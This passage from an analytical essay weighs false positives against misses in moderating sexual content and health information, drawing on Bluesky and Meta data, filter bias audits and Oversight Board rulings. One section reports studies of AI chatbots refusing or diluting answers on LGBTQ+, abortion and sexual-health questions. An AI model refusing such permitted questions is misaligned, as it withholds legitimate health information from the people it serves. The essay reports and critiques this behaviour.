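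At 20%, the self-examination picture falls between the two thresholds for removal. A platform that can only remove or ignore posts should remove it, while one that can also label posts should label it. Adding a milder response raises the threshold for the harsher one, so a company that defends a removal by citing the harm of a miss must also explain why a label wouldn't have been enough.

Human review is another option. If a reviewer costs 2 units per item and is always right, review is the best choice for items with a probability between about 3% and 90%. Below that range, labeling the item or doing nothing has a lower expected cost. Above it, the platform does better to remove the item immediately.

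Both kinds of error are far more serious with suspected CSAM, since a report can lead to the rescue of a child or the arrest of an innocent person. A platform can hide an image on slight suspicion, have someone review it quickly, and report it only if the reviewer still suspects CSAM. Amazon, which has admitted to over-reporting, could in principle set a higher threshold for reporting an image than for deleting it.

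### How Bluesky labels sexual posts

Bluesky comes fairly close to this arrangement. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.7 million labels that the network's default service put on posts in 2025. About 94% were one of four sexual labels. Users can change what each label does, but most of the effect comes from the default.

| Label | What it covers | Default | Posts | Median delay after posting |
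|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Explicit sexual images | Hide | 7.4 million | 5.5 seconds |
| Sexual | Suggestive images without nudity | Warn | 2.2 million | 6.2 seconds |
| Nudity | Artistic nudes, for example | Show | 271,000 | 8.1 seconds |
| Sexual-figurative | Explicit or suggestive art | Show | 135,000 | 10.8 days |

Removal is a separate decision. It typically took Bluesky more than eight hours, and the removed posts most often contained death wishes against political leaders, not sexual content.

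Singh and colleagues treat a delay of seconds as a sign of software and a delay of days as a sign of people. Bluesky's transparency report mostly supports this, but it lists no "sexual-figurative" labels applied by hand in 2025, which doesn't fit that label's delay of almost 11 days. The previous year's report explains the mismatch, because it shows that staff mainly used the label when artists appealed after the software had misclassified a drawing. The delay therefore measures how long artists wait for the milder label after a wrong flag.

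Bluesky also withdrew 206,724 labels from posts, about one for every 50 in the data, and most were kinds that software applies. It typically withdrew a "sexual" label 3.4 days after the post went up. The withdrawals can't serve as an error rate, because many people whose posts were wrongly labeled may never have noticed or complained.

To check accuracy, the team judged about 111 posts for each label. They agreed that every post labelled "porn" was unsafe, along with 94% of those labelled "nudity" and 86% of those labelled "sexual". But they counted a post as correctly flagged if it deserved any label. If the software marks an artistic nude as porn, the flag counts as correct, even though the post is hidden when Bluesky's rules would show it. A graduated system can make many such errors, and these precision figures don't include them.

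Bluesky varies its response by the kind of content but not by the software's confidence score. A picture that scores 0.89 for sexual activity is treated the same as one that scores 0.10, because the "porn" label requires a score of at least 0.90. The team looked at unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 that were harmful, including gore and self-harm as well as sex. In 22 of these, the software had given a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. A warning for scores in that range would have caught those 22 posts, but it would also have produced an unknown number of wrong warnings.

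### Meta's decision to miss more

In January 2025, Meta announced different thresholds for different content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that filters that had scanned for every kind of violation would now focus on illegal and severe ones. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user report, and it would require much more confidence before taking content down. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

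Fortune (2025) lists Meta's examples of severe violations as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Adult nudity is not among them, but Meta's policy is still to remove sexual imagery by default, so it is unclear how far the change affected lawful sexual material.

Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

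A fall in the number of mistakes can overstate the improvement in accuracy. A company that removes half as much with the same precision also makes half as many mistakes, and Meta was removing less in a range of areas. Precision is a better measure of accuracy. Meta first reported it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is a modest gain over the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate. Progress was also uneven, because a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong flags in late 2025.

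The effect on misses is harder to judge. Meta tracks prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to increased sharing of such content and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with these increases, while Meta stressed that most areas hadn't changed. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the rise in violent content was proportionally large but such content remained very rare.

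The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity did not rise in that first quarter. On Instagram it later rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, which would mean the measurement changed and not the content. On Facebook, prevalence then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. If so, a better filter reduced misses without a return to the old thresholds. But Meta had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall may be another change in measurement.

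SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organisation, objects more broadly to the early figures because Meta had changed its rules on matters such as hate speech at the same time. The prevalence of violations could therefore look stable while people saw more of what the old rules prohibited.

According to Fortune, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, said he was worried that Meta would now wait for users to report self-harm, bullying and harassment. People can report a post only after seeing it, and the person it hurts may not be the one who reports it. The Bluesky study partly supports this worry. Among 1,000 random posts, the researchers found 17 that deserved a label of the kind people apply by hand, usually after a report, and Bluesky had labelled none of them. However, Meta said it would continue to look for bullying and hide it from teenagers without waiting for reports.

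EFF (2025), an American digital rights group critical of over-flagging, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging made mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored a great deal of LGBTQ material. But it condemned the accompanying rule changes that allowed more anti-LGBTQ speech. A company can wrongly flag a group's posts less often while exposing the group to more abuse, so each change needs its own defence.

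### Making the company pay for wrong flags

Meta raised its thresholds voluntarily and could lower them again. Supporters of the intermediate view therefore have reason to want rules that make wrong flags expensive for the company, giving it a financial incentive to set better thresholds.

Publishing error rates is the mildest remedy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with a second person and a tiebreaker, and that Meta then calculates the share that broke its rules. Meta reports one global number for each platform, so readers can't tell whether it wrongly removes more content from gay users than from others, or more breast checks than holiday photographs.

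Precision would be the wrong measure for that purpose even if Meta broke it down by group. In the earlier example where minority users received 36% of the wrong flags, the gap appeared in the false positive rate. To calculate that rate, a company has to sample posts it left up as well as posts it removed. It also has to know users' group membership, which many would rather not disclose. Reporting error rates by topic, such as sexual health or gender transition, would not require that information and would still cover much of the material critics worry about.

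A deadline for deciding appeals limits how long a wrong flag lasts. If a wrong removal does a charity one unit of harm a day, a two-day deadline limits the harm to two units per post, as long as the platform decides the appeal correctly. The deadline works best if the post returns automatically when the platform misses it. Automatic return is reasonable for lawful adult and health material but reckless for a suspected abuse image or an intimate picture published without consent, so the deadline has to vary with the content, as the threshold does.

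Compensating wrongly flagged users changes the threshold most directly. In the earlier example, the company lost 1,000 units from each miss and 1 from each wrong flag, although a wrong flag did 20 units of harm. Its threshold was therefore 0.1% when it should have been 2%. Making it pay another 19 units for each wrong flag would correct this. If only one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals and wins, each user who wins would have to receive 190 units to give the company the same incentive.

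Large payments would attract false claims, and a company could avoid paying by broadening its rules so that fewer removals counted as wrong. A company facing expensive lawsuits might also stop searching for CSAM, as Pfefferkorn warned. Compensation is therefore easier to defend for removals and bans over lawful material than for reports of suspected child abuse.

### Where the divisions break down

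The intermediate view needs filters and reviewers to tell the kinds of material apart, and in the hardest cases they can't. An explicit picture of a 19-year-old may look the same as one of a 17-year-old. If there is a 2% chance that the person is under 18, a platform using a cost ratio of 100,000 must act, however many adults it wrongs. The CSAM ratio applies directly to explicit pictures of people who look young, so separate categories do little for those adults. The categories do help with a breast exam on a 60-year-old woman, or with written advice without pictures.

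Categories also overlap when age is not in doubt. Bluesky's "porn" label covers some erotic fantasy art, "sexual-figurative" covers more of it, and both "sexual" and "nudity" include people's pictures of themselves. Singh and colleagues warn that such overlaps could confuse moderators and users. Defenders of stricter filters can add that if a platform treats medical images leniently, some people will present pornography as medicine, which will raise the probability that a "medical" picture breaks the rules.

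Human review looked attractive in the earlier example partly because it cost only 2 units and was always correct. If it costs 10 units, it is the best choice only for scores between 23% and 50%, rather than between 3% and 90%. Reviewers also disagree with each other. The two main annotators in the Bluesky study disagreed about whether a post was safe in about 9% of cases, and they weren't working at a moderator's pace. The work can also harm reviewers. Singh and colleagues list less harm to moderators' mental health as a benefit of automation, and they had an AI model summarise the most disturbing groups of posts so that their own annotators wouldn't have to look at them. The cost of a review should include this harm, which may make up most of the cost when the content is CSAM.

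From the other side, critics can object that a label may amount to removal. Bluesky hides posts labelled "porn" by default, so an artist whose work gets that label loses every viewer who hasn't changed the default setting. Suppose a label hides a post from most of its audience, so that it prevents 90 units of harm if the post is prohibited and causes 16 units if it isn't. Its threshold then rises from 1.6% to 15%, close to the 17% for removal. The case for labelling on slight suspicion therefore holds only for labels that people can easily click past.

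A platform can use age checks to try to keep adult material from children without removing it for adults. But it then needs a second system to decide who is an adult, with its own threshold, misses and wrong flags. If that system wrongly turns away 5% of adults, that is still better than removing the material for everyone, but the other 95% lose some privacy. A woman who has found a lump might have to show her face or passport before she can see how to examine it, and she may reasonably fear a leak that links her name to what she was looking for.

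An age check also doesn't correct a wrong flag on the content. If the filter marks the self-examination picture as adult material and the age check correctly identifies a girl as 16, she can't see the picture.

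## Whether wrong flags fall more heavily on sexual minorities and health information

The charge of unfairness depends on whether filters wrongly flag a larger share of permitted posts when the posts come from sexual minorities or deal with sexual health. Testing this requires comparing the false positive rate for these posts with the rate for other posts. Researchers have measured such rates for pictures of women and men, and have tested how hate-speech filters react to words like "gay". For sexual-content filters and sexual minorities, the evidence still consists mostly of surveys, lists of suspended accounts and a few rulings.

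### Pictures of women and men

The closest test of sexual-content filters is *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), which ran three openly available filters on about 22,700 photographs of people. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the usual name for such filters.) The photographs came from two research collections, one that Google gathered from across the web and one from Microsoft that shows common objects in their surroundings. Annotators had already recorded whether the people looked like women or men. The researchers treated every photograph as harmless, so they counted every flag as wrong.

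| Filter | Google collection, women | Google collection, men | Microsoft collection, women | Microsoft collection, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men in the Google collection, and six times as often in the Microsoft one. Many of the women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture raised the score and found that it depended mainly on faces. In one picture the score came from a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. But CLIP-distance, which the image generator Stable Diffusion has used to black out its own unsafe pictures, treated women and men almost alike. A sexual-content filter therefore need not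 have a large gender gap.

The 28-fold figure probably overstates the bias. Leu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's collection was loosely filtered and may contain more pictures that resemble sexual ones. If its pictures of women more often show swimwear or modelling, that explains part of the gap, and comparing similar poses would shrink it. The test included no pornography, so it can't show whether the filter with the largest gap also caught more prohibited material.

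The study's only observation bearing directly on sexual minorities is that many of the few men whose pictures the filters flagged looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. This is an impression from looking through the flagged pictures, and calculating a rate would require counting how many such men the filters did not flag. The filters also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, so wrong flags did not simply follow social disadvantage, although the collections contained about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people.

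Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, compared pictures with more similar amounts of nudity, because everyone in them was naked. They ran three other filters on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which they counted as permitted. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. When the amount of nudity was similar, then, two filters flagged women more often than men, but less than twice as often, and the third showed no gap. These were mostly older artworks, however, and a filter may treat photographs differently.

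Their data also show how a raw count can overstate bias. All three filters flagged the same 81 artworks, and 75 of these (93%) showed a woman's body. But the collection held four times as many female nudes as male ones, so even an unbiased filter would produce a figure near 80%.

Open filters may also be a poor guide to what platforms remove. Riccio and colleagues obtained 143 artworks that social networks or other online services had removed, and the three filters they tested flagged only 22% to 48% of them. Platforms may have used stricter filters, different rules or human reviewers, and outsiders can't tell which.

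Researchers still use NSFW filters as measuring instruments. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied one to AI-generated pictures to see how often image generators sexualise women of different races. If the filter itself reacts to women's faces, such a study partly measures the filter's bias instead of the generator's.

None of this work recorded sexual orientation or health topics. Pranav and colleagues did consider drag performers, transgender creators and queer sex workers in an exercise on an imaginary filter. But they acknowledge that, because they ran no conventional audit alongside it, they can't show that their method finds harms a technical test would miss.

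### Words such as "gay"

The most thorough controlled test concerns hate speech and abusive language, not sexual content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial services that score text for other companies. The providers were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, a sister company of Google which runs a tool called Perspective. Between March and August 2024, the team sent the services about five million queries from four existing labelled datasets.

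In one experiment, the researchers replaced a term for a dominant group in a sentence with a term for a marginalised one and left everything else unchanged, so any change in the score had to come from that term. Terms for LGBTQ people produced the strongest bias overall and with every service. "Gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. A rise of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past the common threshold of 0.5.

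The likely cause is the text these filters are trained on. In one of the four sets, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech, because the people who collected them were looking for hate. A filter trained on text like this learns to treat "gay" as a sign of hate speech. On a forum where gay people talk to each other, the base rate of hate speech is much lower than in the training text, so flags triggered by the word are usually wrong.

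The services also missed between 33% and 75% of a set of veiled insults that avoid slurs, and Hartmann and colleagues found that these misses hurt LGBTQ and disabled people in particular. Raising the threshold would reduce the wrong flags on harmless sentences about gay people, but it would let through more of the abuse aimed at them. A filter that relied less on single words could reduce both errors.

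Two of the researchers reread a sample of 928 supposed wrong flags and judged that between 2% and 13%, depending on the service, really were hateful, so the reported error rates are somewhat too high. They could not decide about another 9% to 17%. The services may also have changed since 2024, and the test covered only English. Most importantly, the test compares words, not users. A straight journalist's use of "gay" can be wrongly flagged as easily as a gay teenager's, though the teenager probably uses the word more often.

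Earlier work did compare users. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, Cohen (2024), who writes for the University of Southern California's engineering school, describes two studies from the university. In one, Rebecca Dorn and her colleagues found that moderation software gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by non-binary people. A higher average score doesn't prove more wrong flags, because that would also require checking how many of the tweets were abusive.

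The other study dealt with that problem by collecting harmless uses of anti-LGBTQ slurs that queer people have reclaimed and having gender-queer annotators judge their meaning. Five language models did worst when queer people used the words positively or neutrally, and in some cases were right less than 24% of the time. But the examples were chosen to be difficult, and most posts by queer people contain no slur, so the overall gap must be much smaller than this figure suggests.

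Sexual-content filters could plausibly make the same kind of mistake. If most pictures of two men touching in a filter's training data came from pornography, the filter could learn to treat such touching as a sign of pornography. A swap test could check this by comparing the filter's output on matched pictures of same-sex and mixed-sex couples. Hartmann and colleagues' results are a good reason to run this test, but they don't show whether sexual-content filters make this mistake.

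### What AI assistants refuse to answer

When an AI assistant wrongly flags a request, it usually refuses or gives an answer too cautious to be useful. Existing tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure such different things.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) is the best evidence that wrong flags do not fall more heavily on sexual minorities. It tested three versions of each of 50 mental-health questions, in which the user stated no identity, said they were straight, or said they were LGBTQIA+. The model answered every version three times, for 450 answers, and refused none. With only 50 different questions, a true refusal rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no refusals by chance. The study also found a failure that counting refusals would miss. When a woman mentioned only her gender, the model answered as if she had come out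 as bisexual and treated her concern as one about sexual identity.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025), by contrast, found that across 29 sensitive questions, models refused those on LGBTQ+ topics most often, 42% of the time, compared with 22% for those on gender equality. The format of the questions, which came from surveys of people's values, may explain many of the refusals. Some asked for a rating from 1 to 10 of how justifiable homosexuality is, and nearly every model trained to follow instructions refused items of that type, including those about violence and terrorism. A model that won't rate how justifiable homosexuality is hasn't withheld any health information, and some gay users might prefer the refusal.

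Abortion is closer to health information. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer a survey about abortion in the role of 627 women. The model refused to answer for 8% to 10% of the women in each of three runs. The refusal rate varied with every demographic trait tested, and was 8% for white women and 75% for women whose race was given as "Other". The "Other" group must have been small, since the overall rate was no more than 10%.

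The reasons in the model's output were that it could not condone abortion, that some of the survey's answers were stigmatising, or that the role involved a minor. Only the last resembles the child-safety argument for over-flagging. The results also come from a model that over-flagged heavily in Hu's test, so they are weak evidence about the assistants that most people use.

Asking users can reveal diluted answers that a count of refusals misses. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) surveys LGBTQ+ people about why they do or don't consult chatbots on health and relationships. It asks about gender-affirming care, sexual health medication and preparing for a new sexual experience, partly to find out whether the chatbots' answers seem "preachy" or evasive. But a gay man who receives a vague answer about HIV prevention can't know whether a straight man would have received a better one.

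A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could take a hundred ordinary questions about sexual health, state the user's identity in only some versions, and have clinicians judge whether each answer is complete without knowing which version it answers. None of the four studies does this, so they don't test the claim that assistants give worse sexual-health answers to LGBTQ users.

### Surveys of people who publish health information

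CensHERship, a group that campaigns against censorship of women's health content, surveyed nearly 200 creators, healthcare providers, brands, charities and educators. Of these, 96% said platforms had restricted their content, according to *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* (김, 2026), a Korean article that relays the BBC's report on the survey. The restrictions included removals, "sensitive content" screens and shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people.

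People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about censorship. In this one, affected respondents outnumbered the others by 24 to 1. If half of all the people who publish such material had experienced a restriction, they would have to be 24 times as likely to respond as the rest to produce that result. If 80% had, they would have to be only six times as likely. A campaign group recruiting among its own contacts could easily produce a sixfold difference in response, and perhaps a 24-fold one. The survey is therefore good evidence that restrictions are common among these publishers, but not that 96% of them are affected.

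Even if the 96% came from a representative sample, it would not establish a high error rate. It includes anyone who has ever had a restriction, and a charity that posts often gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged just 0.64% of posts, with each error independent of the others, 96% of accounts with 500 posts would have at least one wrong flag. Fashion or fitness accounts might report a similar figure, so without a comparison group that answered the same questions, nobody can say whether women's health accounts fare worse. Some of the reported restrictions may also have been correct under the platform's rules, and respondents can't reliably detect shadowbanning, since a post may reach few people for other reasons.

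The individual cases show more about how the errors happen. The Eve Appeal, a British charity for gynaecological cancers, said that Instagram removed its anatomical drawing of the vulva and that the hashtag for vaginal cancer returned no results. The owner of a company that sells body pillows for pregnant women said that Meta had objected to the word "pregnancy" in her advertisements. The fertility-testing company Hertility said that Meta removed its video about endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, as "political content". If that is right, at least one of the wrong flags on women's health did not come from a sexual-content filter. Meta did not comment on the charity's or Hertility's case, but told the BBC that it allows women's health content and consults health groups about improving its systems.

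An older study by the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American non-profit, looked at Facebook and Instagram ads from 60 women's health companies. The Swaddle's *Women’s Sexual Health Ads Were Censored on Facebook, Finds Report* states that Meta rejected "all their ads" over three years and suspended the accounts of almost half the companies. The claim about ads more plausibly means that every company had at least some rejected.

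If the 60 companies were all ones that had faced advertising censorship, as The Swaddle describes them, the 100% figure is almost uninformative, because any sample chosen that way would produce it. The suspension figure is a little more useful, since a company could have an advertisement rejected without losing its account, but it applies only to companies already in trouble with Meta.

The study has one stronger piece of evidence. Most of the rejected advertisements included words such as "vagina" or "vaginal dryness", but Meta's published examples of permitted advertisements included one for a lubricant that relieves vaginal dryness. Rejecting an advertisement that closely matched this example would have been a wrong flag by Meta's own standard.

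The center also complained that suggestive advertisements for men's sexual health stayed up. Comparing men's advertisements with women's is the right approach, but a collection of men's advertisements that Meta accepted omits the ones it rejected. The study doesn't report what share of permitted advertisements Meta rejected in each category. If Meta rejected 30% of those for menopause products and 5% of those for erection pills, the complaint would be sound.

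### The dispute over suspended Instagram accounts

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship of reproductive and sexual health material, said that Instagram had suspended more than 100 "queer and creative" accounts in April 2026 alone. Star Observer's *Meta Has Allegedly Suspended Hundreds Of LGBTQIA+ And Sexual Health Accounts* lists drag performers, nightclubs in Amsterdam, sexual health educators and Sydney Sauna, a licensed venue with more than 5,000 followers. Repro Uncensored said that organisations sharing information about HIV prevention were also affected.

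The best-known case was Bellesa Boutique, a sex toy retailer with more than 700,000 followers, many of them women and LGBTQ users. Meta said the account had broken its rules on sexual solicitation more than three times. According to Wells's *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April*, Bellesa's chief executive replied that Meta had never given her clear examples. Bellesa later claimed that Meta had penalised it for using the word "clitoris". An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the posts that Meta objected to.

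According to The Advocate's *Instagram censorship crackdown sparks alarm among LGBTQ+ creators*, Meta responded to the broader list by saying that most of the accounts were active again, three did not exist, and some had previously been suspended by mistake and quickly restored. A spokesperson also said that everyone on the platform is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on group affiliation are "baseless".

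These replies weaken the count less than they seem to. An account that is active again may well have been suspended wrongly, since platforms restore accounts when they find a mistake. The fact that most of the listed accounts are back online therefore supports the critics at least as much as Meta, although it does mean that many suspensions were temporary. It is fair to question how carefully the list was compiled, since three of the accounts on it did not exist, but removing them changes the count little.

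The spokesperson's statement about bias addresses only deliberate targeting, while critics such as Waldman claim that a group can bear a heavier burden without anyone intending it. Meta could test that claim with its own records, but its denial included no error rates for LGBTQ accounts or any others.

The critics' count also has a serious gap, because a list of suspensions can't be used to compare rates without the total number of accounts and the rate for other users. Suppose there are 200,000 accounts of the kind that Repro Uncensored follows, and Instagram wrongly suspended 100 of them, or 0.05%, in April. That would be five times the overall rate if Instagram wrongly suspended 0.01% of all accounts that month, but the same as the overall rate if it wrongly suspended 0.05%.

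It also mixes errors with decisions that may have followed the rules. Sydney Sauna described itself as a place where consenting adults can connect, and denied ever using Instagram for solicitation. A broad enough rule might still cover such a business, in which case the complaint is about the rule, not a wrong flag.

In December 2025, more than 50 organisations accused Meta of restricting queer and reproductive health accounts, and the complaints have continued. In late November 2026, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reported that Repro Uncensored had counted over fifty LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in a single week. Assigned Media is a trans news site that openly takes sides, and the article includes no response from Meta. The count is higher than April's weekly average of roughly 25, but Repro Uncensored may also be receiving more reports as more people hear of it. The article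 says that Instagram also suspended pro-Palestinian and anti-fascist accounts, and that of the No Kings protest movement. If all these suspensions had the same main cause, it was not a sexual-content filter.

### Rulings by the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can examine the post itself and the rule Meta applied, which isn't possible with an outside list. Three of its rulings are relevant here, and the Board found against Meta in all three.

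In January 2021, the Oversight Board overturned the removal of an Instagram post from Brazil that used photographs, some with uncovered nipples, to show the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's software had removed it under the rule against adult nudity, but that rule made an exception for breast cancer awareness, so the flag was wrong by Meta's own standard. Meta had conceded the mistake and restored the post before the Board ruled.

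The ruling on the two fundraising posts for top surgery mainly concerned the rule against sexual solicitation. The Board also criticised the nudity policy for treating people differently by sex and gender.

In 2026, the Board overturned the removal of a Brazilian post celebrating lesbian relationships. Star Observer reports that Meta had removed it under its policy on adult sexual exploitation. But in the passage Star Observer quotes from the ruling, the Board criticises Meta for repeated errors on slurs that people use about themselves, which the hateful conduct policy permits, and on posts with several pictures. The case therefore seems to be about reclaimed language. If so, it belongs with the evidence from Dorn and from Hartmann and colleagues, and doesn't support a claim about sexual-content filters.

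The rulings are the most reliable evidence that particular flags were wrong, because the Board examined each one with access to Meta's reasoning. They can't show how often Meta wrongly removes similar posts, because the Board takes a tiny share of the appeals it receives and prefers cases that raise wider problems. The three rulings against Meta do show that errors affecting these groups come from at least three different rules. Fixing the nudity filter would have protected the breast cancer post but probably not the other two.

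### The data that would settle the question

A decisive study would start with a random sample of both flagged and unflagged posts. People who don't know what the platform decided would judge which posts its rules permit. The researchers would then calculate the false positive rate for each group or topic.

Singh and colleagues have shown that much of this is possible on Bluesky. They judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default service had labelled and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 84% of the labels, but the service had labelled only 22% of the random posts they considered harmful. Those figures cover every kind of harm and rely on the researchers' own judgments, and the researchers didn't compare groups of users. Comparing topics would require the same method with more posts.

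The rarer wrong flags are, the more posts researchers need. To distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, they need about 2,300 permitted posts from each group, using the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one). To distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, they need about 23,500 from each. A platform can avoid most of that work by sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately and then scaling up the results, as in this invented example.

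| | Sexual health | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 |
| Flags that were wrong, from a sample | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong flags in total | 1,200 | 300 |
| Unflagged posts that are permitted, from a sample | 99% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Precision is 40% for both topics, yet the platform wrongly flags permitted posts about sexual health four times as often.

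Judges who share the biases of the people who labelled the filter's training data would count biased flags as correct. Researchers could reduce this risk by using two panels, one with many queer members, and publishing the wrong-flag rates based on each panel's judgments. If both panels found that wrong flags fell more heavily on sexual minorities or health information, the judges' biases would be an unlikely explanation. If only one did, the dispute would be mainly about what counts as sexual.

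Matched pairs avoid part of this problem. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the couple is same-sex. The filter flags only the same-sex picture in 60 pairs and only the other picture in 20. If it treated both kinds of couple alike, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The researchers don't need access to users' private information, and they don't have to agree on how strict the filter should be, only that it should be equally strict for both couples. The experiment would show whether the filter discriminates, but not how many users that affects.

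On most networks, outsiders can't see removed posts, so researchers need the company's cooperation or a legal right to its data to do the full study. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms when they study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this access doesn't extend to separate moderation services such as Perspective, even when other websites rely on them to decide what to remove.

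## What a wrong flag costs and whether it can be undone

People who make the child-safety argument assume that a wrong flag usually does little harm and can be reversed on appeal. Whether they are right depends on what the company does with the flag. A chatbot may refuse a question, or a platform may hide a post, close an account, accuse its owner of child abuse or report them to the authorities. The harm generally grows in that order, and appeals are hardest to get for the most serious accusations.

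### Refused questions and hidden posts

If a chatbot refuses to tell a woman when she can have sex after a hysterectomy, she can lose a few minutes rephrasing the question, searching the web or calling her surgeon. If she is too embarrassed to ask again, she goes without the answer and the developer never finds out. But most questions are easy to answer from another source, so the claim that wrong flags are minor is most plausible when a chatbot refuses a question.

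Hiding a post affects everyone who would have seen it. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears complaints about social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) describes a real case much like the charity's breast-check picture. Facebook had removed an image of someone examining themselves for testicular cancer, although Meta's nudity rule makes an exception for self-examination. The centre recommended restoring it behind a warning screen. Its decisions took 64 days on average, so a charity that lost a post from a month-long awareness campaign would probably get it back after the campaign ended.

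A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), Instagram removed 1.70 million items in the EU under its adult nudity rule in the first half of 2025, and demoted 1.85 million as nudity or sexual activity. Software made 92% of the removals and all the demotions. Meta says a demotion doesn't mean an item broke its rules, so its estimate that about one in ten removals is a mistake doesn't cover demotions. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting complaints about demotions only in March 2026.

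### Health information

Irene Breen, chief executive of a small Irish company called BellaMoon, said that Meta had objected to the word "pregnancy" in advertisements for BellaMoon's pillows. Meta reclassified the company as a medical-condition advertiser in January 2025, according to The Independent's *‘They made us feel like pregnancy was a bad word’*. Breen removed "pregnancy" from the company's advertisements, product names and web addresses. Over ten months, BellaMoon spent more than £100,000 on advertising that she says didn't reach the right people, and the share of its traffic that came from Meta advertisements fell from 70% to 20%. Meta lifted the restriction after ten months of talks, 김 reports, but BellaMoon didn't recover the money.

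Meta denies having blocked the advertisements and told The Independent that it had only limited the potentially sensitive information such companies could share with it. The £100,000 is more consistent with this account than with a complete ban, since BellaMoon was evidently still paying for advertisements. But an advertiser that can't tell Meta who bought its product may struggle to reach similar customers, so the restriction could have caused most of the damage Breen describes. Because the restriction came from a rule about health data, the case shows how much a long restriction can cost a small business, but not that sexual-content filters often cause such losses.

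*Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (Pinsof and York, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, describes similar removals. EFF collected nearly 100 submissions from clinics, educators, researchers and others after platforms removed or suppressed their posts about reproductive health. Meta often cited its rule against trading in prescription drugs, although most of the posts gave factual information. For example, it restricted the Miscarriage+Abortion Hotline's account and locked a clinic's account after a post about mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. EFF judged that almost none of the posts and accounts had broken the platforms' rules. Because EFF had asked for stories of censorship, the submissions can't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that mistakes can be hard to correct. In several cases an account came back only after journalists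 drew attention to it or someone with a contact inside Meta stepped in.

Some publishers try to avoid flags by writing "seggs" for "sex", using asterisks or emoji, or avoiding a subject altogether. A reader who searches for the proper medical term may then not find their advice. In a CensHERship survey, 53% said they censored themselves and 64% said they had lost revenue, according to Hybrid's *Why the Government needs to address censorship of women's health*. Like the group's 96% figure for restrictions, these percentages are probably too high for health publishers in general. An appeals process can't undo self-censorship, because the platform has made no decision to reverse.

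None of this evidence measures anyone's health. EFF and CensHERship heard from publishers about removals, money and wording, but did not follow the people who would have read the posts. A removal can delay someone's treatment only if that person would have seen the post, doesn't find the advice elsewhere, and then puts off seeing a doctor.

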